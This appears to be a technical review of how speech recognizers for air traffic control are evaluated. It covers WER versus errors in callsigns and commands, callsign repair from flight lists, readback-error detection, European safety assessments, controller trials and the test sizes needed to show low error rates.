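| Recording | WER | Unsafe notes (of 272) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.54% | 37 (13.6%) |
| Steady noise, 15 dB | 17.25% | 74 (27.2%) |
| Steady noise, 10 dB | 18.02% | 70 (25.7%) |
| Steady noise, 5 dB | 20.63% | 110 (40.4%) |

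The mildest noise added 0.71 points to WER and doubled the number of unsafe notes. Going from 15 to 10 dB raised WER by about the same amount, but the number of unsafe notes fell by four. Much stronger disturbance clearly raised both. When other people's speech overlapped the consultation at 5 dB, WER reached 54.68 percent and about nine notes in ten were unsafe.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that lost negations, such as "fever" for "no fever", are one cause. But at 15 dB, the number of consultations with a lost or added negation rose only from 52 to 55, an increase too small to explain 37 more unsafe notes. Small changes in the transcript that a doctor would have ignored may have affected the note-writing model. The noise may also have corrected some words while damaging others, so the net change in WER would understate how much the text changed.

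Physicians checked the reference facts, but no one compared GPT-5.2's scores with physicians' ratings of the notes. The "unsafe" rate therefore depends on three models: the recognizer, the note writer and the judge. The test is good evidence that a small change in WER can accompany a large change in the final notes, but weaker evidence about how many patients would be at risk.

### What would settle the question

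Large differences in WER predict well which recognizer makes fewer dangerous errors when the recordings and the extraction software are the same. This held at Prague, Vienna and Daytona Beach, and the exceptions in VoiceCodeBench involve values that WER partly ignores. Differences of less than about two points aren't a reliable guide. For differences in between, the evidence is mixed, because a WER a few points lower came with fewer callsign errors at Frankfurt but not at Daytona Beach.

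Many everyday uses of WER rely on differences in the unreliable range. Park and Yang, like Wee and colleagues, kept the version of each model with the lowest WER on a validation set, but the versions saved during one training run often differ by only a point or so. The differences between the leading systems on public leaderboards are even smaller.

An experiment could show how large a difference in WER has to be before it predicts fewer dangerous errors. It would need about 20 recognizers, many with similar WERs, and several training seeds for each adapted model. All of them would transcribe the same recordings from several airports, and people would mark the callsigns, levels, headings and runways. Some transmissions would contain no callsign, so that any callsign a recognizer invented would count as an error. The normalization rules and extraction software would stay fixed, and the transcripts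 would be scored without corrections from radar data.

Twenty recognizers make 190 pairs. For each pair, the researchers would record the difference in WER and whether the recognizer with the lower WER also made fewer errors in critical fields. If it did so in about half of the pairs with a given difference, choosing by WER would be no better than a coin toss for differences of that size. WER alone would be enough to choose a recognizer once the difference was large enough that this happened in, say, 95 percent of pairs. The answer might differ between callsigns and levels, so the researchers would need to analyze each field separately.

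In offline testing at Frankfurt, the system got 2.6 percent of callsigns wrong or missed them. At that rate, the test would need about 7,000 transmissions to collect the 180 errors required to detect a one-fifth reduction. The analysis would also have to resample whole speakers or recordings. Baumgartner and colleagues recommend similar resampling for comparing systems with close scores in their benchmark.

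A much easier first step would be to score the nine fields for the ten models that Park and Yang trained with different seeds. The 133 callsigns are too few to tell individual models apart, but the scores would show whether the seeds that gave a lower WER also tended to preserve more callsigns.

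## Should context be allowed to repair a callsign before it is scored?

An air traffic control centre knows from surveillance data and flight plans which aircraft are in its airspace. Software can use their callsigns to correct one that the recognizer got wrong. This raises callsign scores considerably, but it can hide a mistake that the controller or pilot made. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to score callsigns before or after correction.

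### Boosting and matching

There are two main ways to use the list. The first, *boosting*, works during recognition. Many recognizers build a *lattice*, a network of word sequences that could fit the sound, each with a score. Boosting raises the scores of sequences that contain a listed callsign. If "austrian two three one" and "austrian three three one" fit the sound almost equally well and only the second flight is on the list, the recognizer outputs the second.

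*Matching* compares the finished text with the list and picks the closest callsign. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2021), in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety*, give the example of "speed bird two alfa four" ("speed bird" is the radio name of British Airways). If the list contains only BAW3A4, their software selects that aircraft but gives the result lower confidence. Matching can also complete a shortened callsign, so that "three charlie charlie" becomes the full callsign of the only flight that fits.

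### Gains since 2001

Schäfer (2001) used context more strictly in *Context-Sensitive Speech Recognition in the Air Traffic Control Simulation*, a doctoral thesis published by the European air safety organization EUROCONTROL. Schäfer built a model of a controller that used the simulated traffic to predict what the controller might say next. The recognizer then searched only the predicted sentences, about 2.4 percent of those it would otherwise have considered. Thirteen people, ten of them licensed controllers, directed simulated flights towards Frankfurt, once with the predictions and once without. Some used only standard phrases, and the others could also use common variants.

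| Phrases allowed | Predictions | Instructions wrong | Only the callsign wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 13.3% | 1.0% |
| Standard | Yes | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| Standard and variants | No | 24.4% | 3.0% |
| Standard and variants | Yes | 11.9% | 0.5% |

Schäfer ignored differences in wording and counted an instruction as right if the callsign, type and value were right. The recognizer can't output a sentence that the model failed to predict. Schäfer suspected that this caused a considerable share of the remaining errors but couldn't count these cases from the logs.

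Later systems use boosting, which favours listed callsigns without excluding all others. Motlicek, Prasad and colleagues tested it in *Automatic Speech Analysis Framework for ATC Communication in HAAWAII* on about 900 transmissions from the London area and 1,100 from Icelandic airspace. HAAWAII was a European research project, led by DLR, on recognizing the speech of controllers and pilots.

| What the recognizer favoured | London WER | London callsigns correct | Iceland WER | Iceland callsigns correct |
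|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5% | 86.7% | 12.4% | 87.9% |
| Single words from listed callsigns | 7.4% | 88.0% | 12.3% | 90.7% |
| Whole listed callsigns | 6.7% | 93.3% | 12.1% | 90.5% |
| Only the true callsign | 6.4% | 96.1% | 11.6% | 94.7% |

In London, boosting whole callsigns halved the share of wrong ones, from 13.3 to 6.7 percent, while WER fell by less than a point. The last row is a theoretical best case, since a real system doesn't know in advance which aircraft the speaker means. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports the callsign accuracy from that row, about 96 and 95 percent.

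Matching produced larger gains in the 2021 study by Helmke and colleagues. From human transcripts, their software found 99 percent of callsigns with the list and 75 to 84 percent without it, depending on the airspace. From the output of a recognizer with six hours of local training data, it found 95 percent with the list and 79 percent without it in one airspace, and 85 percent with it and 60 percent without it in another. These gains are probably overstated, because the software had produced the reference callsigns with the help of the same list and people had checked only some of them.

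Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues report in *The HAAWAII Framework for Automatic Speech Understanding of Air Traffic Communication* that the list raised the recognition rate for whole commands by more than 20 points. However, giving the list to both the recognizer and the extraction software may add nothing. At Prague and Vienna, callsign recognition was slightly lower when both had the list than when only the extraction software did.

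Blatt and Klakow (2024), in *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding*, added aircraft positions. Controllers tend to give each type of command in particular parts of the airspace, so a descent instruction is more likely to be for some aircraft than for others. Their model first measures how similar the transcript is to each listed callsign. It then identifies the type of command and estimates how likely each aircraft is to receive that type at its current position. A small neural network combines the two scores.

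Blatt and Klakow tested the model on about 100 transcripts from Prague, to which they had added errors. Where WER exceeded 60 percent, the extra information improved callsign accuracy by up to 15 percent over similarity alone. The model also named the right aircraft 37 percent of the time when it received no transcript, while guessing among the roughly 30 aircraft in the area would have been right about 3 percent of the time. A callsign score after repair can therefore include correct answers that did not depend on speech recognition.

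Most such studies use their own recordings and lists, which makes the gains hard to compare. Li and colleagues included candidate callsigns in their ATCCaps data set, so different groups could test their repair methods on the same material.

### Why score the repaired callsign

A controller normally sees only the final result. If the software highlights an aircraft on the radar screen or fills in its label, it needs to be the right aircraft, whatever the recognizer first wrote. In a trial with 12 Vienna controllers, cited by Helmke and colleagues in the HAAWAII framework paper, 4 percent of commands were missing from the labels or wrong when the software filled them in, compared with 11 percent when controllers did it by hand. Controllers judge such a system by its labels, so scoring the raw transcript would miss much of what they care about.

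Scoring without the list can also penalize a system for something the speaker left out. Without the list, the 2021 software missed 16 to 25 percent of callsigns even in perfect transcripts, partly because pilots and controllers shorten them. A human listener fills in the missing part from the radar screen or the previous exchange.

### What the repair can erase

Suppose a controller means to call Austrian 331 but says "austrian two three one". The recognizer transcribes this correctly, but only AUA331 is on the callsign list, so the software changes the callsign to "austrian three three one". The transcript no longer shows the controller's mistake. If the crew of Austrian 331 doesn't answer, an investigator who reads the transcript will think they ignored a correctly addressed instruction.

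The same repair would be right if the recognizer had made the mistake:

| Controller says | Recognizer writes | After repair | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| austrian three three one | austrian two three one | austrian three three one | Corrects the recognizer's error |
| austrian two three one | austrian two three one | austrian three three one | Erases the controller's error |

Matching receives the same text in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Boosting still uses the sound, but by design gives it less weight.

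How often a repair erases a real slip depends on how good the recognizer is. Let e be the chance that the recognizer turns a listed callsign into a similar one that isn't on the list, and s the chance that the speaker does so. Of all the callsigns that the software repairs, the share that were really the speaker's mistakes is about

s / (s + e)

If speakers say a callsign wrong in 0.1 percent of transmissions and the recognizer gets one wrong in 5 percent, about 2 percent of repairs erase a speaker's mistake. If a better recognizer gets one wrong in only 0.5 percent, the share rises to 17 percent. Repair therefore becomes less useful and more misleading as recognition improves.

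Repair can also replace a harmless recognition error with a dangerous one. In an example from the HAAWAII framework paper, a controller said "lufthansa four four six" and the recognizer wrote "lufthansa four five six". No such flight was on the list, but DLH446 and DLH457 were, each one digit away from the recognized text. The software chose DLH457 because the previous transmission, five seconds earlier, had been for that flight. Without the repair, the callsign would have matched no aircraft and the software could have rejected it. Instead, the software assigned the instruction to the wrong flight, and the result looked normal.

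The list may be incomplete. In *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues had no flight plans for the Icelandic airspace, and the surveillance data lacked 10 percent of the callsigns that controllers and pilots used. A system that can choose only from the list would get all of these wrong. Their software found more than 96 percent of the callsigns in human transcripts, so it must have kept at least some that weren't on the list.

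### Detecting readback errors

Repair is riskiest when the software is meant to find human mistakes such as *readback errors*, in which a pilot's repetition differs from the controller's instruction. Studies that Helmke and colleagues cite in the 2021 paper found that controllers caught about 90 percent of these errors on en-route frequencies, 63 percent in towers and 50 percent in approach control.

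Detection software can't simply compare the words. A controller may say "reduce one eight zero knots until DME four miles" and the pilot may correctly answer "one eighty to DME four". The system that Helmke and colleagues describe therefore works in several steps:

1. It transcribes the controller's and the pilot's transmissions.
2. It turns each into an annotation under the European rules.
3. It pairs the pilot's answer with the instruction to the same aircraft.
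4. It compares the two, ignoring harmless differences such as the order of commands or a missing unit.
5. It warns the controller of a mismatch and cancels the warning if the controller corrects the pilot.

In Chung's example, the controller clears an easyJet flight to flight level 110 and the pilot reads back 130. A system can find this error only if it keeps the pilot's "three". A recognizer that used the controller's instruction to predict the readback might change "one three zero" to "one one zero". Because about 98 percent of readbacks are correct, even a program that ignored the pilot and copied the controller's instruction would have the right values in about 98 percent of cases, but it would never detect a readback error.

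The callsign is harder to deal with. The software needs it to pair the two transmissions, and pilots often leave it out. In one study that Helmke and colleagues cite, the callsign was missing or incomplete in about a quarter of all readbacks and in 42 percent of the wrong ones. The list and the previous transmission help to identify the aircraft in these cases. But a wrong callsign can itself be the error, because another crew may have taken the instruction. In the studies cited, pilots answered a transmission meant for someone else in 0.2 to 0.8 percent of cases, and the people involved noticed only 39 percent of these. Changing the pilot's callsign to the one the controller used would remove the evidence of the error.

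### Results and false alarms

Readback errors are rare, so even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. Helmke and colleagues' 2021 calculation assumes that 2 percent of readbacks are wrong. If the software recognizes 92 percent of controllers' commands and 85 percent of pilots', and the errors are independent, it gets both right in 0.92 × 0.85, or 78 percent, of exchanges. If it extracts a wrong command from 0.6 percent of controllers' instructions and 2 percent of readbacks, at least one of the two is wrong in about 2.6 percent of exchanges. In 10,000 exchanges this gives:

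- 200 readback errors, of which the software detects about 156;
- 9,800 correct readbacks, of which about 254 set off a false alarm.

About 62 percent of the alarms are then false. To bring this down to 10 percent, the combined rate of wrong commands would have to fall to about 0.2 percent. The paper's conclusion gives 0.5 percent as the limit, but by its formula more than 20 percent of alarms would still be false at that rate. Helmke and colleagues therefore suggest rejecting doubtful commands, or using several recognizers and warning the controller only when all of them agree.

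The later study by Helmke and colleagues tested such a system, which combined fixed rules with a trained model. It detected 81 percent of the readback errors in real recordings from Icelandic airspace. In trials where six controllers staged difficult errors, it detected 80 percent, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. The project summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, gives a similar detection rate of 82 percent but reports that 67 percent of alarms were false.

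The difference may come largely from how common the errors were. Suppose a system detects 80 percent of readback errors and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of correct readbacks. If 20 percent of readbacks are wrong, as might happen in a staged trial, 9 percent of its alarms are false. If 2 percent of readbacks are wrong, 55 percent of its alarms are false.

Real errors are also hard to collect. According to slides from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, checking 2,000 exchanges yielded only 87 samples, too few for training. The HAAWAII team therefore generated 129,000 artificial exchanges, 79,000 of them with errors.

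More recent work uses large language models. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one to sort readbacks into correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard and unknown, with 91 percent accuracy. The researchers made the faulty readbacks by altering correct ones from Chinese air traffic, and they gave the model human transcripts, so the test included no recognition errors. Chung's system works from audio, but the paper gives only individual examples and no detection rate. It cites a 2024 comparison in which people checking readbacks were right 95.6 percent of the time and an automated system 59.9 percent.

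### Completing a callsign and changing it

Scoring rules differ in how much inference they allow. Park and Yang's field scoring at Daytona Beach allows none, while the European annotation rules require the full callsign the speaker intended.

The European rules combine two operations that could be scored separately. One completes a callsign by adding parts the speaker left out while keeping every word they said, and the other changes a callsign by replacing a word they said.

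| Speaker says | On the list | No inference | Completion only | Changes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "three charlie charlie" | One flight that ends this way | three charlie charlie | Full callsign | Full callsign |
| "austrian two three one" | AUA331 only | austrian two three one | AUA231, not on the list | AUA331 |

For detecting readback errors, filling in the missing parts of a shortened callsign is much safer than correcting the parts that were spoken, because it can't alter a spoken digit. It can still pick the wrong aircraft if the right one is missing from the list of candidates. Banning all inference suits a test of the recognizer alone, but such a test can't show whether a system would identify the right aircraft from a shortened callsign.

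### What two scores would show

A test could report two callsign scores, one before repair and one after. The first would compare the recognizer's output with the words the speaker said, and the second would compare the system's final callsign with the aircraft the speaker meant. For "austrian two three one", the unrepaired text would be correct under the first score and the repaired text under the second.

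The difference between the scores before and after repair would show how much a system depends on its list of expected callsigns. This matters when comparing airports, because a short list makes repair easier. In the HAAWAII framework tests, the list averaged 9 callsigns on the Frankfurt apron and 51 in London. The score before repair would also indicate how the system might perform if the surveillance data failed.

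The two totals don't show how many callsigns the repair damaged, though. In the London boosting test, accuracy rose from 86.7 to 93.3 percent, a net gain of 66 callsigns in every 1,000. The list may have corrected 66 and damaged none, or corrected 90 and damaged 24. Reporting the corrected and damaged callsigns separately would show which happened.

With matching, researchers can easily score the text before repair because the original still exists. With boosting, they have to run the recognizer a second time without the list.

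Tests of a system for detecting readback errors also need to count how many of the speakers' own mistakes in callsigns and values remain in the final transcript. Ordinary recordings contain too few of these mistakes to measure this well, so speakers would have to make some on purpose for the test.

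## How accurate is accurate enough, and how can it be shown?

A speech recognizer can make some errors and still be useful, but how many depends on what people do with its output. The scores described so far don't set a limit on acceptable errors. Even the risk weights that controllers gave to callsigns and flight levels only rank errors against each other.

### Four uses

| Use | If the software misses something | If the software gets something wrong |
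|---|---|---|
| Searching an archive of recordings | A transmission doesn't appear in the results | An investigator opens the wrong recording and hears that it is wrong |
| Highlighting the aircraft that is speaking | The controller looks for it, as today | The controller looks at the wrong aircraft |
| Filling in a radar label | The controller enters the value | A wrong value stays unless the controller notices it |
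| Warning of a readback error | The controller has to catch the error alone | A false alarm interrupts the controller |

Searching tolerates the most errors because the recording still exists and a flight usually appears in several transmissions. Park and Yang's best model at Daytona Beach got 76 of 133 callsigns (57 percent) fully right. At that rate, if errors were independent, a search for a flight with five transmissions would find at least one of them 98.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.43⁵). A search would be much less reliable for something said only once, such as a wrong readback.

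### The European safety assessment

European rules require a safety assessment before an air traffic centre can use new technology. *Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment* (Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues, 2023) assesses prototypes for approach and en-route control. It covers highlighting based on pilots' speech, highlighting based on controllers' speech, listing the controller's commands in a window and filling in radar labels, but not readback alarms.

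They went through each use step by step with air traffic experts and found eight hazards. One is a late result. Four are missed and wrong callsigns, counted separately for pilots and controllers. The other three are a missed command, a wrong or invented command, and a command shown for the wrong aircraft.

The assessment method sorts hazards by the worst effect they could trigger, and sets a maximum rate for each class:

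| Effect | Maximum rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Accident | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Serious incident | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Major incident | 1 in 100,000 |
| Significant incident | 1 in 1,000 |
| No immediate effect on safety | None |

Three controllers, together with system designers and safety experts, judged that none of the eight hazards had a significant effect on safety. Controllers already work with missing and wrong entries, and monitoring tools help to catch them. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues therefore didn't derive accuracy requirements from the rates in the table. They based them on what controllers need to do their work:

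- The system should recognize more than 85 percent of controllers' commands and 75 percent of pilots'.
- Wrong or invented commands should stay below 2.5 percent for controllers and 5 percent for pilots.
- The callsign should arrive within one second of the end of the transmission, and the rest within two seconds in 99.9 percent of cases.
- The system should not highlight a callsign when its confidence is low.
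- Recognition rates should not differ significantly between common types of command.

Much depends on the judgment that the hazards are minor. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a controller who trusts a wrong highlight may clear the wrong aircraft and change its path. The last requirement is also demanding. The Frankfurt apron system would fail it if controllers regularly used both GIVE_WAY and CONTACT commands, because it did far worse on GIVE_WAY.

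The limits are too loose for readback alarms. By Helmke and colleagues' calculation, a system that barely met the four percentages would detect 64 percent of wrong readbacks, and about 85 percent of its alarms would be false.

### Simulations of Madrid and Vienna

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues drew their evidence from two simulations with different priorities. In the Madrid simulation, two controllers handled night traffic with a system that highlighted an aircraft only if it recognized the complete callsign and found it in the flight plans. The designers expected the system to recognize only 50 to 85 percent of callsigns, in return for almost no wrong ones. It highlighted no wrong aircraft, but the controllers said they would accept an occasional wrong highlight if the system missed fewer callsigns.

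In the Vienna simulation, the software filled in radar labels for 12 controllers in medium and heavy traffic. A value became final after ten seconds unless the controller rejected or corrected it. WER was 3.1 percent, and 0.6 percent of callsigns were wrong. Of the 12,600 commands that belong in the labels, the software recognized 92.5 percent and got 2.4 percent wrong, which met both requirements for controllers. Across all 17,100 commands, the error rate was 2.8 percent, which is above the limit.

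The controllers corrected only about half of the software's failures. After their checks, 219 of about 6,400 commands, or 3.4 percent, were still wrong or missing in the labels. When they filled in the labels by hand, 617 of 6,320 commands were wrong or missing. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues report this as 11.6 percent, but the counts give 9.8 percent. The software was still clearly better, and it cut the time controllers spent on the labels from 12,700 seconds to 405.

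But the two totals may contain different kinds of error. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues describe the errors in hand-filled labels as largely missing values. At an error rate of 2.4 percent, the software would have entered about 150 wrong values in 6,400 commands, and the total of 219 doesn't separate these from missing ones. Wrong values are harder to notice than missing ones, so the comparison can't show whether the labels became safer in every respect.

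### Trials in control towers

Ohneiser, Helmke and colleagues, in *Understanding Tower Controller Communication for Support in Air Traffic Control Displays*, report three trials from late 2021 to mid-2022 with 22 controllers in simulated towers. Each trial used a different system. The controllers in Germany and Norway worked in simulated remote towers, where they see the airport on screens. In the German trial, each controller handled three airports at once.

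| | Germany | Norway | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Command types covered | up to 63 | up to 21 | 6 |
| Commands spoken | 7,560 | 993 | 454 |
| WER | 5.1% | not calculated | 16.9% |
| Callsigns recognized | 98.4% | 81.2% | 89.8% |
| Commands recognized | 91.4% | 76.0% | 64.6% |

The trials defined command rates differently. In the German trial, every part of a command had to be right. The Norwegian trial ignored units, qualifiers and conditions, and the Italian one checked only the callsign, type and qualifier. Ohneiser and colleagues also swap the two worst results in their conclusion, giving 65 percent for callsigns and 81 percent for commands.

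The German figures come from running the system again on the recordings after the trial. During the trial, WER was 13.6 percent and the system recognized 91.7 percent of callsigns. In the runs where controllers saw its output, it recognized 82.9 percent of commands, below the 85 percent requirement. The rate was 89.4 percent for commands that appeared on the controllers' displays. A centre that relied on the offline figures would expect about half as many missed or wrong commands as its controllers would see.

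The software had little effect on workload. Neither the German nor the Italian trial showed a significant difference in the ratings that controllers gave after each run. In the German trial, these ratings were slightly worse with the software, but ratings collected every five minutes were slightly better. Traffic was light to moderate, so there was little workload to reduce.

In the trials, some controllers in Germany tended to rely too much on the software when it worked well. Controllers in Norway felt that they had lost the chance to check themselves, because they no longer entered their own instructions. Controllers may therefore catch fewer of the errors that a more accurate system still makes.

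Controllers also spoke closer to standard phraseology when the software was helping them. In Germany, live callsign recognition was 94.2 percent in runs where the software helped controllers and 89.1 percent in runs where it did not. A test on old recordings may therefore understate how well a system will do with controllers, but pilots who don't know about the software have no reason to adapt their speech to it.

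### Human errors as a yardstick

People mishear each other at a measurable rate. Cardosi, Brett and Han (1996), in *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, studied 48 hours of recordings from eight US approach control facilities. About 1 percent of readbacks contained an error, and in 40 percent of those cases the controller missed the error or nobody corrected it. About one readback in 250 therefore contained an error that was never corrected.

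Pilots answered 79 of the messages (0.8 percent) with a different callsign from the one the controller had used, and about half of these mismatches remained unresolved. These figures probably understate mishearing, because pilots gave a full readback to only 60 percent of messages, and a misheard level would go undetected if the pilot just answered "roger".

Headings accounted for 36 percent of the readback errors, frequencies for 26 percent and altitudes for 17 percent. Relative to how often pilots read each one back, errors were most likely in frequencies and least likely in altitudes. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) examined ten hours of en-route traffic from 2016 and also found that frequency changes caused most of the readback errors. In the same recordings, almost 2 percent of transmissions were overlapped or blocked by others.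 No recognizer can recover words that nobody could hear, so some errors will remain.

AIN's *Archer, Jeppesen ForeFlight To Bring ATC Transcription to Mobile Devices* (2026) reports a much higher figure from two companies that plan to sell transcription to pilots. They put readback errors at over 25 percent for transmissions with four or more instructions, but the article gives no source for this. Cardosi and colleagues also found more errors in longer messages, but described the increase as slight and steady.

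Software that just meets the limit of 2.5 percent wrong commands can be better than a person at filling in labels but worse at listening. Controllers left 9.8 percent of commands wrong or missing when they typed them into labels, while pilots got 1 percent of readbacks wrong. The pilots' error rate per command is probably even lower, because one readback can contain several commands.

### How large a test has to be

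A test can show that errors are rare only if it is large enough. If a recognizer gets a share p of callsigns wrong and errors are independent, the chance of no errors in n callsigns is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Put the other way, a test with no errors in n cases shows with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that fewer than 1 callsign in 1,000 is wrong takes about 3,000 callsigns without a single error. The required number grows if the test allows some errors:

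| Error rate to rule out | No errors in the test | One error | Ten errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 120 | 190 | 680 |
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 17,000 |

A short test that allows no errors often fails good systems. A recognizer with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the limit, would fail a test of 3,000 callsigns about a quarter of the time. If the test used 17,000 callsigns and allowed ten errors, a recognizer only twice as good as the limit would also fail about a quarter of the time.

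Scores in the middle of the range are uncertain too. For a share p of n cases, the 95 percent margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). For the 76 of 133 callsigns at Daytona Beach, the margin is 8.4 points, so the true rate could be from about 49 to 66 percent. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 9,400 callsigns.

In the Vienna test, the error rate was 2.4 percent in 12,600 commands, with a margin of about 0.27 points, so the true rate could be as high as 2.7 percent. The system met the 2.5 percent limit in the test, but the test doesn't show with 95 percent confidence that its true rate is below the limit.

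Even that margin assumes independent errors. If each speaker contributes m commands and ρ is the correlation between errors by the same speaker, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The 12 Vienna controllers gave about 1,050 commands each. A correlation of only 0.001 between errors on the same controller's commands would double the variance, as if there were half as many commands, and widen the margin of error to about 0.4 points. Recording more speakers would therefore narrow the margin more than recording the same ones for longer.

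Trials can't show directly that software meets the accident rates in the safety assessment. Even showing that it meets the limit for significant incidents, 1 in 1,000 flight hours, would take 3,000 flight hours without one, and the limit for major incidents would take 300,000. A safety case for such rates has to multiply together quantities that a trial can measure, such as how often the software enters a wrong value and how often the controller misses it.

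### The same recognizer in new airspace

A large test in one place is weak evidence of accuracy in another. The engine from the Vienna trial was later used in DIAL, a DLR project on a digital assistant for controllers, set in a sector of upper airspace over Germany. Bhattacharjee, Motlicek and colleagues, in *Customization of Automatic Speech Recognition Engines for Rare Word Detection*, report that its WER rose from 3.1 to 13.9 percent.

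The main cause was the names of waypoints, the points that controllers use to direct aircraft. Many are invented five-letter words such as "kosek", and few of the new ones were in the recognizer's training data. It found only 24 of 443 spoken waypoints. Missing a name also made errors in neighbouring words more likely, because the language model uses the name as context. The system recognized far fewer than half of the commands to contact another controller or fly directly to a waypoint. It did much better on CLIMB commands, which contain only standard words and numbers.

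The test exaggerated the rise in WER because the researchers had deliberately added many local names. In ordinary traffic, WER might hide errors in these names. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite an analysis of US radio speech in which the ten digits made up about 40 percent of the words and 550 words covered 95 percent. Local names are mostly in the remaining 5 percent, so a recognizer could miss nearly all of them and its WER would rise by only a few points.

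The researchers then boosted the local names, without new training recordings. The number of waypoints found rose to 256 and WER fell to 9.55 percent. A second correction, which rescored the recognizer's candidate transcripts, brought WER to 9.43 percent but lowered the share of detected waypoints that were correct from 93 to 88 percent. The system still missed about two waypoints in five.

Test results can also go out of date at the same site. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that parts of the list of names usually change every month, so a recognizer that nobody updates will gradually get worse.

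### Transcription for pilots and contract towers

Ryan (2026), in *ForeFlight to Add AI-Powered ATC Transcriptions*, reported on 17 November that Archer Aviation, which develops electric aircraft, would bring its ZEE model to ForeFlight Mobile, an app that pilots use on iPads. The model will transcribe radio calls on the device without an internet connection. Archer trained it on more than 100,000 hours of air traffic recordings.

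The app's developer, Jeppesen ForeFlight, is still measuring how the model performs on real recordings. According to AIN, Archer says the model is as accurate as operations demand, but the companies have published no figures and expect to give more details in early 2027.

*Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 1 December that Midwest Air Traffic Control Service plans to use the same model. The company runs more than 100 air traffic facilities in the United States and abroad. Its staff would search transcripts alongside surveillance data for incident investigations, quality reviews and training. Neither company has given a date.

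A transcript shown to pilots in flight needs to be much more accurate than one used by investigators. An investigator who doubts a transcript can play the recording. A pilot would compare the text with the clearance as heard, and if they differ, either the pilot or the software is wrong. Suppose the pilot mishears 1 percent of clearances. If 5 percent of transcripts are wrong, the software is wrong in about 84 percent of disagreements, and pilots may learn to ignore it. If 0.1 percent are wrong, that share falls to about 9 percent.

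An average accuracy figure for the model wouldn't show whether it is accurate enough. Archer also trains it on aircraft positions from a network of more than 6,000 receivers, so anyone reporting a callsign score would need to say whether the model had used such data to choose among nearby aircraft. An iPad without a connection may not have that data.

### What would settle the question

A centre could answer the question for its own airspace in two stages. In the first, the software would run in the background during normal work without showing its output to anyone. People would then check the transcripts and count wrong, missing and invented values for each critical field. Collecting enough speech would be easy. Cardosi and colleagues reported 9,409 clearances in 48 hours, or about 200 an hour, and at that rate one controller's position would produce 3,000 in about 15 hours. Checking them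 by hand would take much longer, and the recordings should come from many controllers and pilots.

In the second stage, controllers would use the software in a simulator, and the researchers would plant wrong values to measure how many the controllers catch. If the software gets a share e of commands wrong and controllers catch a share c of those errors, e × (1 − c) of the commands stay wrong. In the Vienna results, e was 2.4 percent and c was about half, which leaves about 1.2 percent wrong. In Cardosi and colleagues' recordings, 0.4 percent of readbacks stayed wrong. To reach that level with controllers still catching about half the errors, the software would need an error rate below 0.8 percent. If the errors were independent, a background test of about 2,100 commands with no more than ten wrong would show that the software meets this limit.

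The catch rate would need measuring again whenever the software improved, because controllers may check a more accurate system less carefully. The background test would need repeating at each new site and after major changes to the waypoints or callsigns in use.
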